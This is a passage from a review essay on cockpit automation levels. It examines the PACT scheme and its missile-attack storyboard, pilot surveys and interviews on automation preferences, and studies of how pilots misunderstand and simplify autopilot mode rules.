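Pilots can use preset defaults for these levels, select levels while planning the flight, or change them in flight by voice, touch screen or buttons on the throttle and stick. They can also agree to rules under which the computer changes the level by itself. Taylor and colleagues call such an agreement a contract, a word they borrowed from aircrew who co-operate in air defence. The contract sets which level a task starts at, which other levels it may move to, and under what circumstances.

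Their main example is the release of chaff, a cloud of reflective material that confuses a missile's radar. The task is at level 5 by default, so the computer releases chaff without asking. In some circumstances, such as when less than 30% of the chaff remains, the level may drop to 4, 2 or 0, but not to 3 or 1.

Suppose a missile radar detects the aircraft when it has 60% of its chaff left. The computer releases some without any action from the pilot. If only 25% is left, the contract lowers the task to level 4, and the computer announces the release and carries it out unless the pilot cancels. The aircraft is still protected if the pilot is busy, but a pilot who knows that a more dangerous missile site lies ahead can cancel the release and save the chaff for it.

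At level 2, the computer would recommend chaff and the pilot would have to release it. At level 0, the pilot would have to think of it unaided. In both cases a pilot who did nothing would get no chaff, however close the missile was, whereas a drop to level 4 would keep the aircraft protected by default. Taylor and colleagues say the pilot could inspect stored details of what triggers each change, but they don't explain when the level would fall to 2 or 0 instead of 4.

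It is also strange that the contract excludes level 3 but allows level 2. Level 2 demands more of the pilot during a missile attack, because he has to read the advice and then operate the chaff control himself, whereas at level 3 he would only have to approve. Sparing him a question during the attack is therefore a poor reason to exclude level 3. The example may have been meant to show that contracts can skip levels, without much thought about which ones. A real pilot would still have to remember the gap or look it up.

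PACT solves the decoy problem that Taylor's three categories leave unsolved. It allows automatic release while chaff is plentiful and a veto once chaff is scarce. To do this, it adds a level that the three categories lack and a rule for when to use it.

### Six seconds of a missile attack

Taylor and colleagues wrote a mission storyboard that shows several contracts in use together. A pilot is flying home at low altitude after bombing an airfield when a surface-to-air missile radar detects the aircraft. The computer assistant, ODIN, prepares five responses: jamming the radar (level 3), turning to put the threat at the aircraft's side (level 2), releasing chaff (level 5, dropping to 4), launching a flying decoy (level 3) and switching the jammer off again (level 5).

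The timeline for the radar contact, the jamming, the turn and two releases of chaff covers about six seconds. If Dell does nothing during that time, he refuses the jamming and the turn, but the system still releases the chaff. The stock falls below 30% between the two releases, so his silence, which had no effect on the first, counts as consent to the second. Dell can't rely on any general rule about what his silence means, though there may be good tactical reasons for treating jamming and chaff differently.

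ODIN's cockpit messages show Dell whether he needs to act. "Option jam" and "Option beam right" are for actions that need his approval, "About to chaff" is for a release he can cancel, and "Auto chaff" is for an automatic one. If the wording is consistent, he doesn't have to remember which level each task is at. He only has to know that an option lapses if he ignores it and that "about to" means the action will happen unless he cancels it. This is much easier to learn than six levels for five tasks, and it is probably the design's best feature for a pilot under load.

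In the storyboard's next, harder test of the arrangement, the chaff system fails and Dell looks down to restart it while a missile approaches. Flares go off automatically. ODIN detects that Dell is looking at the chaff controls and repeats a spoken warning until he acknowledges it. Finally it starts an automatic evasive turn, which Dell interrupts with a last-ditch manoeuvre of his own. The pilot's power to interrupt matters a good deal here, although we can't tell from the story whether his turn was better than the computer's.

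Later, when Dell needs an airfield he can reach on his remaining fuel, the re-routing task is at level 2. ODIN displays two routes and recommends one, and Dell asks for more information on both before he accepts the recommendation. This is roughly what the aircrew at Cambridge wanted, since he gets the facts he needs to make a choice. But Dell is fictional, so his requests reflect what the scenario's writers thought a pilot would ask for.

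### Two sets of three

PACT and Taylor's sentence both divide automation into three categories, including one called automatic, but the boundaries between the categories differ. This difference is a reason not to treat PACT as the source of the claim about pilots, or as a test of it.

PACT's commanded mode is manual operation, which Taylor's categories leave out. Its assisted mode includes his advisory category (levels 1 and 2), his semi-automatic category (level 3) and the veto rule (level 4). A pilot who knows only that a task is in assisted mode can't tell whether the computer will wait for a request, offer advice, ask for approval or act unless stopped.

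If pilots do think in Taylor's three categories, PACT's three modes don match them. A control structure that strictly followed Taylor's sentence would separate giving advice from acting with approval, but PACT's modes don't. PACT's six levels fit the categories better, but only because there are enough of them to mark nearly every boundary.

Taylor and colleagues add to the confusion by calling the assisted mode semi-automatic. Their term covers both a computer that responds only when the pilot asks it something and one that fires chaff while the pilot is looking elsewhere. Perhaps Taylor had PACT's broad middle range in mind when he wrote that pilots recognize a semi-automatic kind of autonomy, and then defined it by its most typical level. That would explain the resemblance, but nothing in PACT's definition shows that pilots made these distinctions first.

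The design suggests that Taylor, in recommending a cognitively simple structure, may have meant a simple top layer over a more complicated system. The pilot would think mainly in terms of three modes, while the four assisted levels remained available for planning and for the computer's automatic changes. This approach depends on the pilot being able to ignore the lower layer in flight, and the storyboard gives reasons to doubt that.

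### Where the complexity went

PACT gives the pilot six levels instead of ten, and with contracts the pilot does not have to choose among them during an attack. But whoever writes a contract must choose a starting level for the task and decide whether the computer may move to each of the other five. That gives 32 combinations for each starting level, or 192 possible contracts for a single task, not counting the choice of what triggers a change.

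No pilot would go through 192 contracts for chaff. Each task could have a sensible default, and the pilot might change one or two. But whoever writes the defaults then makes the choice, and the pilot has to understand the writer's reasons well enough to predict what the computer will do. For example, if a contract drops chaff from level 5 to level 2 at 30%, the pilot needs to know this before the missile arrives.

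Moving work from the cockpit to the briefing room is usually worthwhile, because a pilot at a desk has time to think and is not under fire. It also satisfies the rule from the Pilot's Associate, at least during the flight. However, pilots can't foresee everything when they plan. For example, a contract based on the quantity of chaff doesn't account for whether the next threat is more dangerous than the current one, unless somebody included that condition.

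Some of the complexity also returns to the cockpit when contracts take effect. In the last part of the storyboard, ODIN concludes that Dell is stressed and possibly disoriented, and then changes the levels of five functions. It raises flight control from 1 to 2, ground-collision avoidance from 2 to 3, and both electronic countermeasures and flares from 3 to 4. It lowers the missile-avoidance manoeuvre from 3 to 2 because fuel is short.

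Each change is reasonable. A disoriented pilot needs more help with decoys, and an automatic turn could use fuel the aircraft doesn't have. But Dell is poorly placed to keep track of the changes, because the computer is making them after it has assessed him as unable to cope. Ignoring a message about flares now counts as consent, when a moment earlier it counted as refusal. The system lists the new defensive settings on a display, where Dell can question or override them. When he asks why they changed, it gives the reason as "Reduced pilot capacity" but doesn't tell him what his silence now means for each task.

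The levels in the storyboard are hard to follow even on paper. Flares go off at level 5 against the first missile, but about a minute later their planned level for the journey home is 3. Jamming is at level 3 for the first radar contact and level 4 for the second, and then the planned level for electronic countermeasures is 3 again. Contracts could explain these changes, for example by raising the level while a missile is approaching. The storyboard doesn't include such a rule, so a reader has to guess, as would a pilot who had forgotten the contract.

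A further scale sets how forcefully the system presents its messages. Its five steps are background, hinting, influencing, directing and compelling. They are numbered so that 1 is the strongest, whereas in PACT the strongest computer role is 5. Pilots would probably never need these numbers, because a loud "Pull up" is clear without them. But the scale shows that a control structure that looks simple to the pilot can have a complex design behind it.

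PACT removed some complexity by dropping distinctions that the ten-level scale makes among systems that act alone. It moved most of the rest into contracts, and some of that complexity returns whenever a contract changes a level in flight. The arrangement could still be easier for pilots than choosing every level by hand, but finding out would require watching pilots use it.

### One test pilot and a script

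On 23 March 2001, the team gave the Ministry of Defence a final demonstration of the system at Farnborough. Squadron Leader Phil O'Dell, a fast-jet test pilot, flew the storyboard successfully and repeatedly. He presumably flew it in a simulator, since the storyboard is set in 2015 to 2020 and features a fictional aircraft under missile attack.

The demonstration shows that the parts worked together and that a skilled pilot could operate them through a hard mission. That is an achievement for a research project, and a six-level scheme that no pilot could use would have failed at this point. Taylor and colleagues also describe the levels as intuitive and easily controllable, but the demonstration only weakly supports that description. Test pilots are better than most at mastering unfamiliar controls, and a pilot who flies the same script repeatedly knows which missile comes next.

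O'Dell wasn't an outsider either. Taylor and colleagues thank him and three other RAF officers, Mark Hopkins, Mike Seares and Pat Cafferky, for operational advice during the project. The fictional pilot's full name, Mark "Dell" Cafferky-Seares, appears to combine theirs. Pilots clearly contributed to the Cognitive Cockpit, and their advice may well have improved PACT. But when the people who advise on a design also try it out, their success is weak evidence of how a squadron pilot who had never seen it would respond.

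The mission was designed to be too difficult for a pilot without adaptive help, but the paper reports no flights by unaided pilots, so it isn't clear whether it was that hard. The paper also reports no flights with a simpler set of levels. If O'Dell succeeded because ODIN found good routes and warned him about missiles, he might have done as well or better with three levels instead of six.

The disorientation episode, with its five changes of level, has even less evidence behind it. Taylor and colleagues added it to the storyboard for their 2002 paper, and they report O'Dell flying the missile attack and the re-routing, but not this episode. They also say the computer would need more knowledge from experts before it could support a disoriented or unconscious pilot. So the strongest case for the veto rule, that of a pilot who can't respond, rests most on reasoning.

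Expert judgement still deserves some trust here, because Taylor and his colleagues had little data to work from. The preface to the 1998 proceedings of NATO RTO describes the research and design data on crews in complex systems as poorly organized and not well developed. Designers in that position have to rely on people with experience, and PACT looks like the work of people who had thought hard about what pilots would tolerate.

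But the programmes offer more support for the judgement that pilots would tolerate six levels than for the finding that they think in three categories. The Farnborough team already had a script, a working system and a list of moments at which the pilot had to respond. With a dozen squadron pilots, it could have run the same missile attack under PACT and under a version with only Taylor's three settings, then counted the missed prompts and the chaff left at the end.

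## Surveys and interviews: how users sort automation and what they prefer

Asking pilots what they think is much cheaper than testing them in a simulated missile attack, and researchers have done it often since the late 1980s. Most of the pilots they asked flew for airlines and used automation every working day. Surveys are a good way to find out what pilots prefer, and they can also show how pilots classify automation, as long as the questions don't supply the categories.

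### The NASA survey and its three levels

Tenney, Rogers and Pew (1995), in *Pilot Opinions on High Level Flight Deck Automation Issues*, surveyed pilots of the newest airliners of the day for NASA. They sent out 160 copies of a 94-question survey and got 132 back, 47 from pilots of the Boeing 747-400, 46 from pilots of the Airbus A320 and 39 from pilots of the McDonnell Douglas MD-11. The pilots were volunteers who averaged about 12,700 flying hours, and each received $150 for responding.

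Tenney and colleagues wanted to know how many levels of automation are meaningful to pilots. Taylor assumes the answer to a very similar question. They had planned to ask about Billings's continuum, which they counted as six levels, but found some of the distinctions so subtle and ambiguous that they doubted pilots could give reliable opinions about them. Riley's 1989 scheme was even more elaborate, with seven levels of machine intelligence and twelve of autonomy, for 84 combinations. Tenney and colleagues therefore cut the list to three levels: unassisted pilot performance, shared performance and fully autonomous operation.

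The researchers therefore chose the number three before questioning any pilots. Their difficulty in telling six levels apart still gives Taylor mild support. If specialists with plenty of time struggled, pilots under load probably would too, although clearer definitions might have helped both.

The three levels also differ from Taylor's. Unassisted performance is manual operation, and autonomous operation is roughly his automatic category. The shared level covers everything in between, including both a computer that only displays a route round a storm and one that flies the route when the pilot presses a button. The survey can't show whether pilots distinguish advisory from semi-automatic systems, because no question separated the two.

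For each level, the pilots rated nine possible benefits and eighteen worries from 1 to 5. Tenney and colleagues reasoned that different ratings would show that pilots saw real differences between the levels, which would be hard to argue without statistically significant differences in the ratings. The table gives some of the averages, where 5 means full agreement or high concern.

| Item | Unassisted | Shared | Autonomous |
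|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit: keeps me involved | 4.24 | 4.14 | 3.15 |
| Benefit: keeps me informed | 3.18 | 4.21 | 3.99 |
| Benefit: reduces workload | 1.88 | 3.42 | 4.08 |
| Benefit: increases safety | 2.25 | 3.82 | 3.90 |
| Worry: extremes of workload | 3.83 | 3.10 | 3.32 |
| Worry: loss of pilot skills | 1.85 | 3.11 | 3.90 |
| Worry: complacency | 2.30 | 3.13 | 3.95 |
| Worry: more time looking down at equipment | 2.67 | 3.54 | 4.05 |

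Across all the items, the average benefit was 2.68 for unassisted performance and 3.79 for both of the other levels. The average worry rose with each level, from 2.3 to about 2.9 to 3.29. Tenney and colleagues concluded that pilots had no trouble thinking about three levels, and that the shared level offered as much benefit as full autonomy with less to worry about. Rogers (1995) covers this part of the survey separately in *Automation Promises and Concerns for Three Levels of Automation*, but the 132 pilots are the same, so the paper doesn't add independent support.

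The finding about preference is fairly convincing. Pilots liked help that reduced their workload and kept them informed, and they worried more as their own part in the task shrank. The finding about levels is weaker, partly because some of the differences follow from how the levels are defined. For example, "temperamental devices" worried pilots least at the unassisted level, where there are few devices to worry about.

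Even without that problem, different ratings wouldn't show that pilots think in three categories. Drivers would rate the danger of traveling at 30, 50 and 70 miles per hour differently, but that wouldn't mean they recognize only three speeds.

In another part of the survey, the same pilots also coped with a finer, five-point scale, which ran from unassisted to totally automated performance with three increasing levels of help in between. They marked the highest level their aircraft offered and the level they would ideally use. They wanted more automation than they had for pre-flight work, taxiing, communication and managing tasks, and when workload was high. In climb, cruise, descent and landing, their aircraft offered more than they would ideally use, so a single switch for the whole cockpit would suit them badly.

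### Simple before flexible

Tenney and colleagues also asked the pilots to rank eleven attributes of automation, first by how much each makes automation good and then by how much each makes it trustworthy. Ten came from Billings. The researchers added "simple" because it seemed curiously missing.

The pilots ranked dependability first and predictability second for both good and trustworthy automation. They ranked simplicity third for good automation and fourth for trustworthy automation, well ahead of flexibility, which came seventh and tenth. The survey defined "flexible" as offering an appropriate range of modes and levels, from manual control to autonomous operation.

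The survey results are decent support for the claim that pilots prefer few settings, but they don't prove it. The survey defined "simple" as easy to understand and use, which doesn't specify how many settings a simple system can have. The pilots may also have ranked flexibility low because their aircraft already let them choose between flying by hand, giving the autopilot short commands and following a programmed route. They might have ranked it higher if someone had proposed removing one of these options.

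The high rank for predictability is at least as useful to a designer. An engineer might have to choose between removing one of four settings and making all four behave the same way on every task. The ranking suggests pilots would value the second more, though nobody asked them to make that choice.

Tenney and colleagues note the irony that pilots wanted new automation to be simple, yet wanted it most for planning and managing tasks under high workload, the most complex parts of the job. A simple control for such a system may have to hide much of what the system is doing.

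The answers also varied with the aircraft. The survey asked whether an automatic system should prevent the aircraft from exceeding its safe limits or only warn the crew. On a scale where 5 meant warning only, pilots of the A320, which prevented it from exceeding those limits, averaged 2.67, leaning towards prevention. Pilots of the 747-400, whose system advised them without restricting them, averaged 3.45. MD-11 pilots averaged 3.59.

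In Taylor's terms, the Airbus pilots preferred an automatic system and the Boeing pilots preferred an advisory one for the same job. Their airlines' training may have persuaded them, or they may have grown used to their equipment. Either way, when designers survey pilots about a new control, the answers may mainly reflect which control the pilots already use.

### When pilots would accept a veto

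The most direct evidence on the approval and veto rules comes from *Automation Management Strategies*, in which Olson and Sarter (2000) asked 206 airline pilots about both rules and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred the approval rule and gave control as their main reason. The aircrew at the Cambridge workshop had wanted much the same thing.

The pilots' preference shifted towards the veto rule when time was short, when workload was high and when the task was less critical. This makes sense because a request for approval is most troublesome when the pilot has no time to answer it, and because a pilot can often correct a minor mistake afterwards. If the computer tunes the wrong radio frequency, for example, the pilot can retune it, so a prompt before every change would hardly be worth the interruption.

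These conditions can conflict. Releasing decoys during a missile attack is urgent, which favours the veto rule, but it is also critical, which favours the approval rule. A designer who knows only how each condition affects preferences separately can't tell which rule users would prefer when both apply. A survey could test this by asking about four tasks: one both urgent and critical, one only urgent, one only critical and one neither.

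The NASA survey gives some further support for letting the computer act when the pilot doesn't respond. Pilots rated how much they wanted of "protective automation", which stops the pilot from taking unsafe actions and carries out actions needed for safety if the pilot fails to act in time. On a scale where 3 meant the amount they already had, they put their ideal at 3.4, slightly more than they had. But the definition combines two functions, and pilots might have liked one and merely tolerated the other.

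Olson and Sarter found that pilots moved from one rule to the other as their workload rose, so pilots evidently treat the two as different once they have heard both described. This is a reason to label the rules separately, whereas PACT puts both under its assisted mode. It also counts against offering pilots only Taylor's three settings.

Pilots' preferences about these tasks don't imply that they want a switch with a position for each rule. A designer could use the veto rule for tuning the radio and the approval rule for changing the route, without asking the pilot to choose between them. This would respect those preferences while giving pilots fewer settings to manage. However, a fixed rule couldn't accommodate the shift that Olson and Sarter found when workload rises mid-task.

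### How pilots talk without a list of levels

Interviews let pilots use their own words, so they should come closer to showing how pilots classify automation unprompted. A research group at the University of California, San Diego, interviewed airline pilots who were about to learn to fly the A320. *Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation*, an undated draft about these interviews, traces most of the pilots' remarks to one pattern, in which what the automation does changes what flying feels like, and that in turn affects the pilot. In this pattern, the aircraft "does everything", so the pilot just watches it, and flying gets easier or skills fade.

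Pilots in these interviews mainly contrasted automated aircraft with conventional ones, which they said kept them more involved and more aware of the flight. Some were uneasy about authority, and one didn't want a computer interpreting his control inputs. In the published extracts, pilots don't divide systems into automatic, semi-automatic and advisory. But the interviewers asked about a whole aircraft, which encourages comparison with other whole aircraft. A question about five separate cockpit functions might have produced finer categories.

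Bender, Hayden and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Young Pilots' Perception, Training, and Reliance on Automation*, interviewed seven pilots in training and four flight instructors, all men aged 19 to 27. The trainees said they felt overwhelmed when they had to program the automation while talking to air traffic control and flying the aircraft. Six of the seven said they would disconnect the automation and fly by hand if it gave them trouble, though Bender and colleagues describe the trainees as unanimous on this point in their discussion.

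Under pressure, the main choice for these trainees seems to be whether automation is on or off. Their instructors encourage this by teaching them to fly the aircraft first, then navigate, then communicate, and use automation last. The rule is sensible for a beginner in a light aircraft, who can always fly by hand, but a fast-jet pilot who switches off the decoy system during an attack has to take over its work on top of everything else. The sample is also tiny, and the questions were about training, so the interviews don't establish that young pilots sort automation into only two categories.

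Researchers can also find the distinctions pilots make by looking for unplanned patterns in their answers. In the NASA survey, pilots rated 26 pieces of automation, including on whether using each one felt more like controlling the aircraft or managing the automation. They placed the automatic rudder, which corrects for uneven engine thrust, near the "controlling" end and automatic landing near the "managing" end, close to the flight management computer.

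Taylor's scheme would class both the rudder and the landing system as automatic while they are working, because neither needs the pilot's approval for each movement, but pilots experienced them very differently. In the ratings, systems that felt like something to manage were generally also the ones that drew attention away from the flight. Pilots may therefore distinguish systems by how much looking after they need. The FAA's later categories are closer to this than Taylor's because they depend on what is left for the pilot to do.

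Hutchins, Holder and Hayward (1999), in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, found a pattern that fits Taylor's categories better. They asked 562 Boeing 757 and 767 pilots to agree or disagree with sixteen statements, then analysed which statements drew similar answers. The largest difference, as expected, was between statements favourable and unfavourable to automation. The second largest seemed to concern the pilot's authority over the aircraft, which the researchers hadn't set out to measure and on which Taylor's categories also depend. But this second difference accounted for only 12% of the variation, and its link to authority is the researchers' interpretation.

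Such patterns may also change as pilots gain experience. Hutchins and colleagues found a group of pilots who thought the automation worked well but didn't understand why. This view, which the researchers called "magic", was less common among pilots with more hours in automated aircraft. In an online survey, Leadens (2020, *Pilot Perception Of Automation Use*) found that younger generations of pilots trusted automated systems more and felt more confident using different levels of automation. So even if Taylor was right about the aircrew he knew in 2002, today's pilots may have different views.

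### Why attitudes are a poor guide to behaviour

Hutchins and colleagues took fifteen of their sixteen statements from a 1989 survey by the psychologist Earl Wiener so they could compare the two sets of pilots. The answers were very similar, even though Hutchins's pilots were surveyed nearly ten years later, worked for a different airline and had more than twice as much experience of the aircraft. Both groups agreed, for example, that the automation could still surprise them, and both were divided over whether there were modes they didn't understand.

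This stability could mean that both surveys measured something real about the aircraft. But the San Diego group came to suspect that much of what pilots say about automation is common knowledge in the profession, picked up from colleagues, training and magazines. In the group's later interviews, pilots who had never flown an automated aircraft raised the same concerns as pilots who had. If the group is right, a survey would record pilots' general beliefs about automation, mixed with an unknown amount of personal experience.

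To test this idea, the group used the interviews to predict how pilots' answers to ten of the survey statements would be distributed, such as whether pilots would agree or split into two camps. Nine predictions were right. However, the group already had the survey results when they made the predictions, and they counted a "slight" split as a success. The test makes their explanation plausible but doesn't rule out the simpler one, that pilots learn the same things because the aircraft do behave that way.

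Their doubt about behaviour is easier to accept. Pilots rated the statement "I always consult the flight mode annunciator" (the display that shows which mode the autopilot is in) and tended to agree, averaging 3.61 out of 5. Several who admitted that they didn't always consult it wrote in the margin that they knew they should. Others may have agreed because they knew it was the approved answer, and the survey can't show how many did.

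Pilots also can't reliably compare their error rates in different aircraft. When pilots were asked whether they made fewer errors in automated aircraft than in older ones, their average answer was 3.02, almost exactly neutral. To answer accurately, a pilot would have to remember the errors made in each kind of aircraft, allow for the hours flown in each, and include the errors that nobody noticed. For the same reason, pilots could say whether they preferred three settings or six, but someone else would have to count the mistakes to find out which caused fewer.

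Attitude surveys can be too vague to help designers choose a level of automation. *Army Aviators' Perceptions of Advanced Cockpit Aircraft* (Feltman, Kelley and Curry, 2018) found that 77% of less experienced US Army helicopter pilots, and about 84% of more experienced ones, agreed that advanced cockpit systems could get them into trouble as easily as out of it. The statement covers both systems that advise and systems that act, so a designer can't tell which kind the pilots had in mind. Feltman and colleagues add that peers in the room may have influenced some answers, and that hurried pilots may not have thought much about theirs.

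### Letting pilots make the piles

None of these surveys asked pilots to sort automation into their own categories. Hutchins and colleagues came fairly close by giving their pilots 20 sets of three autopilot mode names and asking which were similar in meaning. But these were modes within one automatic system, such as different ways of climbing or descending, and the researchers left the results for a later report. A similar method would work well for levels of automation.

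Researchers could run a free sorting test with twenty cards, each pairing one of four tasks (avoiding a storm, releasing decoys, managing fuel or tuning the radio) with one of five kinds of behaviour: giving advice, acting if the pilot approves, acting unless the pilot objects, acting and then reporting, or acting silently. Each pilot would sort the cards into any number of piles and then name the piles. Thirty fast-jet pilots and thirty airline pilots would be enough to reveal any large difference between the two groups.

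If Taylor is right, most pilots would put the four advice cards in one pile, the four approval cards in another and the eight cards for the two automatic behaviours in a third. Pilots who care more about the task than about who authorizes it would make four piles, one for each task. Some might separate the systems they have to watch from those they can ignore, which would support the distinction the NASA ratings suggest.

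The four veto cards would be the most informative. Each could share a pile with any of the four approval cards, giving 16 possible pairs, and the act-and-report cards allow another 16. If pilots paired the veto cards far more often with the approval cards, they would be treating a veto as a form of request, and if they paired them more often with the act-and-report cards, as a form of automatic action. Many pilots might also put the veto cards in a separate pile.

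As a check, the researchers could then show each pilot three cards about the same task and ask which is the odd one out. On one card the automation needs the pilot's approval to act, on another the pilot can veto the action, and on the third the automation acts and then reports what it did. The researchers should wait until after this check to ask which settings the pilot would want for each task.

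## Studies of autopilot use: what pilots do with complex modes

Airline pilots already use a control structure with far more settings than Taylor recommended. An airliner's autoflight system, which consists of the autopilot and automatic throttle, typically has more than 20 modes. Simulator studies have tested how well pilots understand these modes and shown what happens when people have to simplify a machine for themselves.

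### Why there are so many modes

Early autopilots did simple jobs such as holding a height or heading. Later ones can also climb to a selected height, descend at a chosen rate, follow a radio beam to the runway and fly away from an abandoned landing, and each job has its own mode. Separate sets of modes control pitch, roll and thrust. Some modes are linked, so when a pilot selects altitude hold on a Boeing 737, the system also switches thrust to a mode that holds speed constant.

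Many modes change without a command. If a pilot selects 6,000 feet and presses the "level change" button, the aircraft climbs in level change mode, switches to "altitude acquire" as it nears 6,000 feet, and switches again to "altitude hold" once level. The pilot selects only the first of these three modes. This is convenient, since few pilots would want to press a button at each stage of every climb.

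Other automatic mode changes protect the aircraft. In vertical speed mode, the pilot chooses how fast to climb, and if the engines can't sustain that rate, the aircraft slows down. Once it is 5 knots below the selected speed and not accelerating, the system switches to level change mode, which has no fixed climb rate and so lets the speed recover.

Each mode change follows a rule. In *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, Javaux (1998) listed 44 rules for four vertical modes of the 737, as the Belgian airline Sabena flew it. He estimated that all the modes together would have more than a hundred, perhaps more than two hundred. The operations manual spread the conditions for a single mode over several sections and was sometimes incomplete or wrong. Javaux also needed a maintenance manual, interviews with instructors and simulator sessions to complete the list, so a pilot who had learned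 the whole operations manual would still not have known all the rules.

Javaux also tried to measure how hard each rule is to apply. One rule puts the aircraft into vertical speed mode if altitude acquire is active, the pilot selects a new height, and the new height differs from the old one by more than 100 feet. If each condition is equally likely to be true or false, a person checking them in order can stop after one check half the time, after two a quarter of the time, and after three the remaining quarter. The average is (½ × 1) + (¼ × 2) + (¼ × 3) = 1.75 checks, which is Javaux's figure.

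The rules for entering altitude hold, level change and vertical speed had the three highest scores because each includes the case of an aircraft already on its final approach, which pilots were known to have trouble with. But Javaux admits that the score doesn't predict what mistakes pilots will make. It also seems to treat every condition as equally likely to be true or false, when some are true on nearly every flight.

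Gawron's *Automation in Aviation* (2019) describes a separate study in which Vakil and Hansman counted the independent paths through the automation of four Boeing aircraft and surveyed 89 transport pilots and four military pilots. This study also linked complexity to trouble, as the mode changes that the pilots found problematic were those with extremely high path counts.

### A go-around that doesn't level off

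In a go-around, the pilot abandons a landing and climbs away. Suppose a 737 is at 1,400 feet on its approach, with both autopilots flying, and the crew have selected 2,000 feet as the height to climb to if they can't land. The pilot sees another aircraft on the runway and presses the go-around switch. The system increases thrust and raises the nose, and the aircraft climbs. The pilot expects it to level off at 2,000 feet, as it does after an ordinary climb.

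In go-around mode, though, the system changes to altitude acquire only under two extra conditions. The selected height must be more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the pilot presses the switch, and the tail must be trimmed for flight on a single autopilot. Here the gap is only 600 feet, so the system never changes to altitude acquire. The aircraft passes 2,000 feet and keeps climbing, perhaps towards other traffic.

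This pilot knows which mode is active. A display reading "go-around" would be correct throughout, but it wouldn't show that the aircraft won't level off. A steady red light warns of the trim condition, but it is at the edge of the pilot's view during a phase of flight when the pilot is mostly watching the main display. Javaux also thinks the light's meaning is obscure.

Rosenkrans (2008), writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, quotes a broader description of mode confusion than the usual one, which also covers crews with a poor mental model of what a mode does. A clearer mode display helps crews who are wrong about which mode is active, but it would not help the pilot in the go-around, who needs to know the rule.

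### What pilots know and where they look

In the early 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods did the best-known research on pilots' knowledge of modes, including a 1994 experiment on pilots' mental models of the flight management system. They found that skilled, qualified airline pilots had clear gaps in their knowledge of the automation and in their ability to control it. Javaux describes two of the problems in detail.

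When a 737 pilot aborts a take-off above 64 knots, pulling the thrust levers back to idle also switches off the automatic throttle. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle is in a different mode and is still pushing the engines towards take-off power. Pulling the levers back doesn't switch it off, and if the pilot lets go, the levers move forward again. The pilot has to disengage the automatic throttle first. Simulator training usually covers aborted take-offs at high speed, where stopping before the end of the runway is hardest, so pilots practise an action that fails at low speed.

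The other problem arises when air traffic control asks an aircraft on final approach to stop descending. Normally the pilot presses the altitude hold switch and the aircraft levels off, but once the autopilot is following the radio beams to the runway, that switch does nothing. One solution is to disconnect the autopilot, turn off both flight directors, reconnect the autopilot and then press the switch. Pilots who don't know this keep pressing the switch.

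In both problems, a familiar action has a different effect because of a mode the pilot isn't thinking about. Javaux doesn't report how many pilots had trouble, so his account is better evidence of where the gaps are than of how common they are.

Sarter later joined a team from NASA, Boeing and the University of Illinois that tracked pilots' eye movements during a simulated flight. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the participants as ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400. They made a one-hour flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles using real airline checklists and procedures. Afterwards, the team tested their knowledge of the automation.

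Events during the flight forced the pilots to deal with the modes. A late runway change deleted the take-off speeds from the computer, and air traffic control instructions took the aircraft off its programmed path, which the pilots then had to recapture. The researchers also put false modes on the display, twice for pitch and once for the automatic throttle, to see whether the pilots noticed. This was a very strict test of whether they read the display, because a false label doesn't change how the aircraft flies.

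The results, published in 2007, showed that the pilots watched basic information such as speed and height much more than the mode indications. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed automatic mode changes. Sometimes they looked at the right label but didn't think about it enough to work out what the aircraft would do next. The researchers blamed both the displays and gaps in the pilots' knowledge.

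These results cast doubt on the earlier survey in which pilots tended to agree that they always consult the mode display. The sample was small, but the pilots were experienced on the aircraft, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the results. Mumaw and Billman point out in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that people can look at something without understanding it, and can be aware of something they haven't looked at. The 747 study is more convincing than eye movements alone would be because it also tested the pilots' knowledge and recorded what they did.

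### How pilots simplify the rules

Javaux attributes these gaps to what pilots encounter in ordinary flying. Pilots tend to forget a condition that is almost always true when they use a rule. The full rule for altitude hold is that pressing the switch holds the present height unless the autopilot is following the beam down to the runway. Pilots use the switch several times on a normal flight but almost never while following the beam, so they remember only that pressing it holds the height. This shorter rule works unless air traffic control makes an unusual request.

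Pilots can also forget whole rules. The protective change from vertical speed mode to level change mode happens so rarely that some pilots don't know about it and are surprised when it occurs.

Pilots also generalize. Level change, vertical speed and take-off modes all switch to altitude acquire near the selected height, so a pilot reasonably concludes that climbing modes level off by themselves and assumes that go-around does too. Experience seldom corrects the mistake, because go-arounds are rare and the two extra conditions are nearly always true when one happens. A pilot could go a whole career without seeing a go-around climb past the selected height, but if it does, another aircraft could be 1,000 feet above.

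Generalizing is often useful. On the 737, pushing or pulling the control column hard enough switches the aircraft from any of the four modes Javaux studied to the same manual steering mode. A pilot can learn one rule instead of four, and it will always be correct.

Javaux's account is plausible, and it explains the altitude hold and go-around mistakes better than a general complaint that automation is too complex. But it isn't well tested. He built it partly to explain findings he already knew, and his estimates of how often each condition arises came from instructors, some of whom rarely flew on the line. Better evidence comes from several cases in which he predicted a difficulty that nobody had reported to him and the Sabena instructors then confirmed it. He still calls the results preliminary and planned experiments to check them.

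If he is right, pilots will simplify the control structure whether or not the designer does, which is a stronger reason for Taylor's advice to keep it simple than the number of settings a person can remember. If the designer leaves it to them, their version will be based on common cases and will be least reliable in emergencies. Mumaw describes much the same outcome at Boeing, where researchers found that pilots learn a limited set of procedures without a framework for working out what the system will do. Boeing aimed to give them a "simple but complete" mental model through better training material, partly because new cockpit designs would take much longer.

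### Testing whether a simple model is good enough

A pilot's model of the automation can't always be both simple and complete, so a designer needs a way to tell which details the pilot can safely ignore. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a formal method for this. The designer describes the real system as a state machine, which is a list of the states it can be in and the events that move it from one state to another. The user's simplified model is a smaller state machine. The designer then runs the two together through every possible sequence of events and looks for points where the user's model incorrectly predicts what the system does.

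The go-around is small enough to check by hand. We assume the trim is always suitable, so only the difference between the current and selected heights matters.

| Event | System, if the gap is over 1,000 feet | System, if the gap is 1,000 feet or less | Pilot's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot presses the go-around switch | Climbing, will level off | Climbing, won't level off | Climbing, will level off |
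| Aircraft reaches the selected height | Levels off | Keeps climbing | Levels off |

The pilot's model treats the system's two kinds of go-around as one. Merging states is harmless if they lead to the same result, as with the four modes and the control column. But the two go-arounds lead to different results at the selected height, and the pilot needs to know which to expect, so the simplified model fails.

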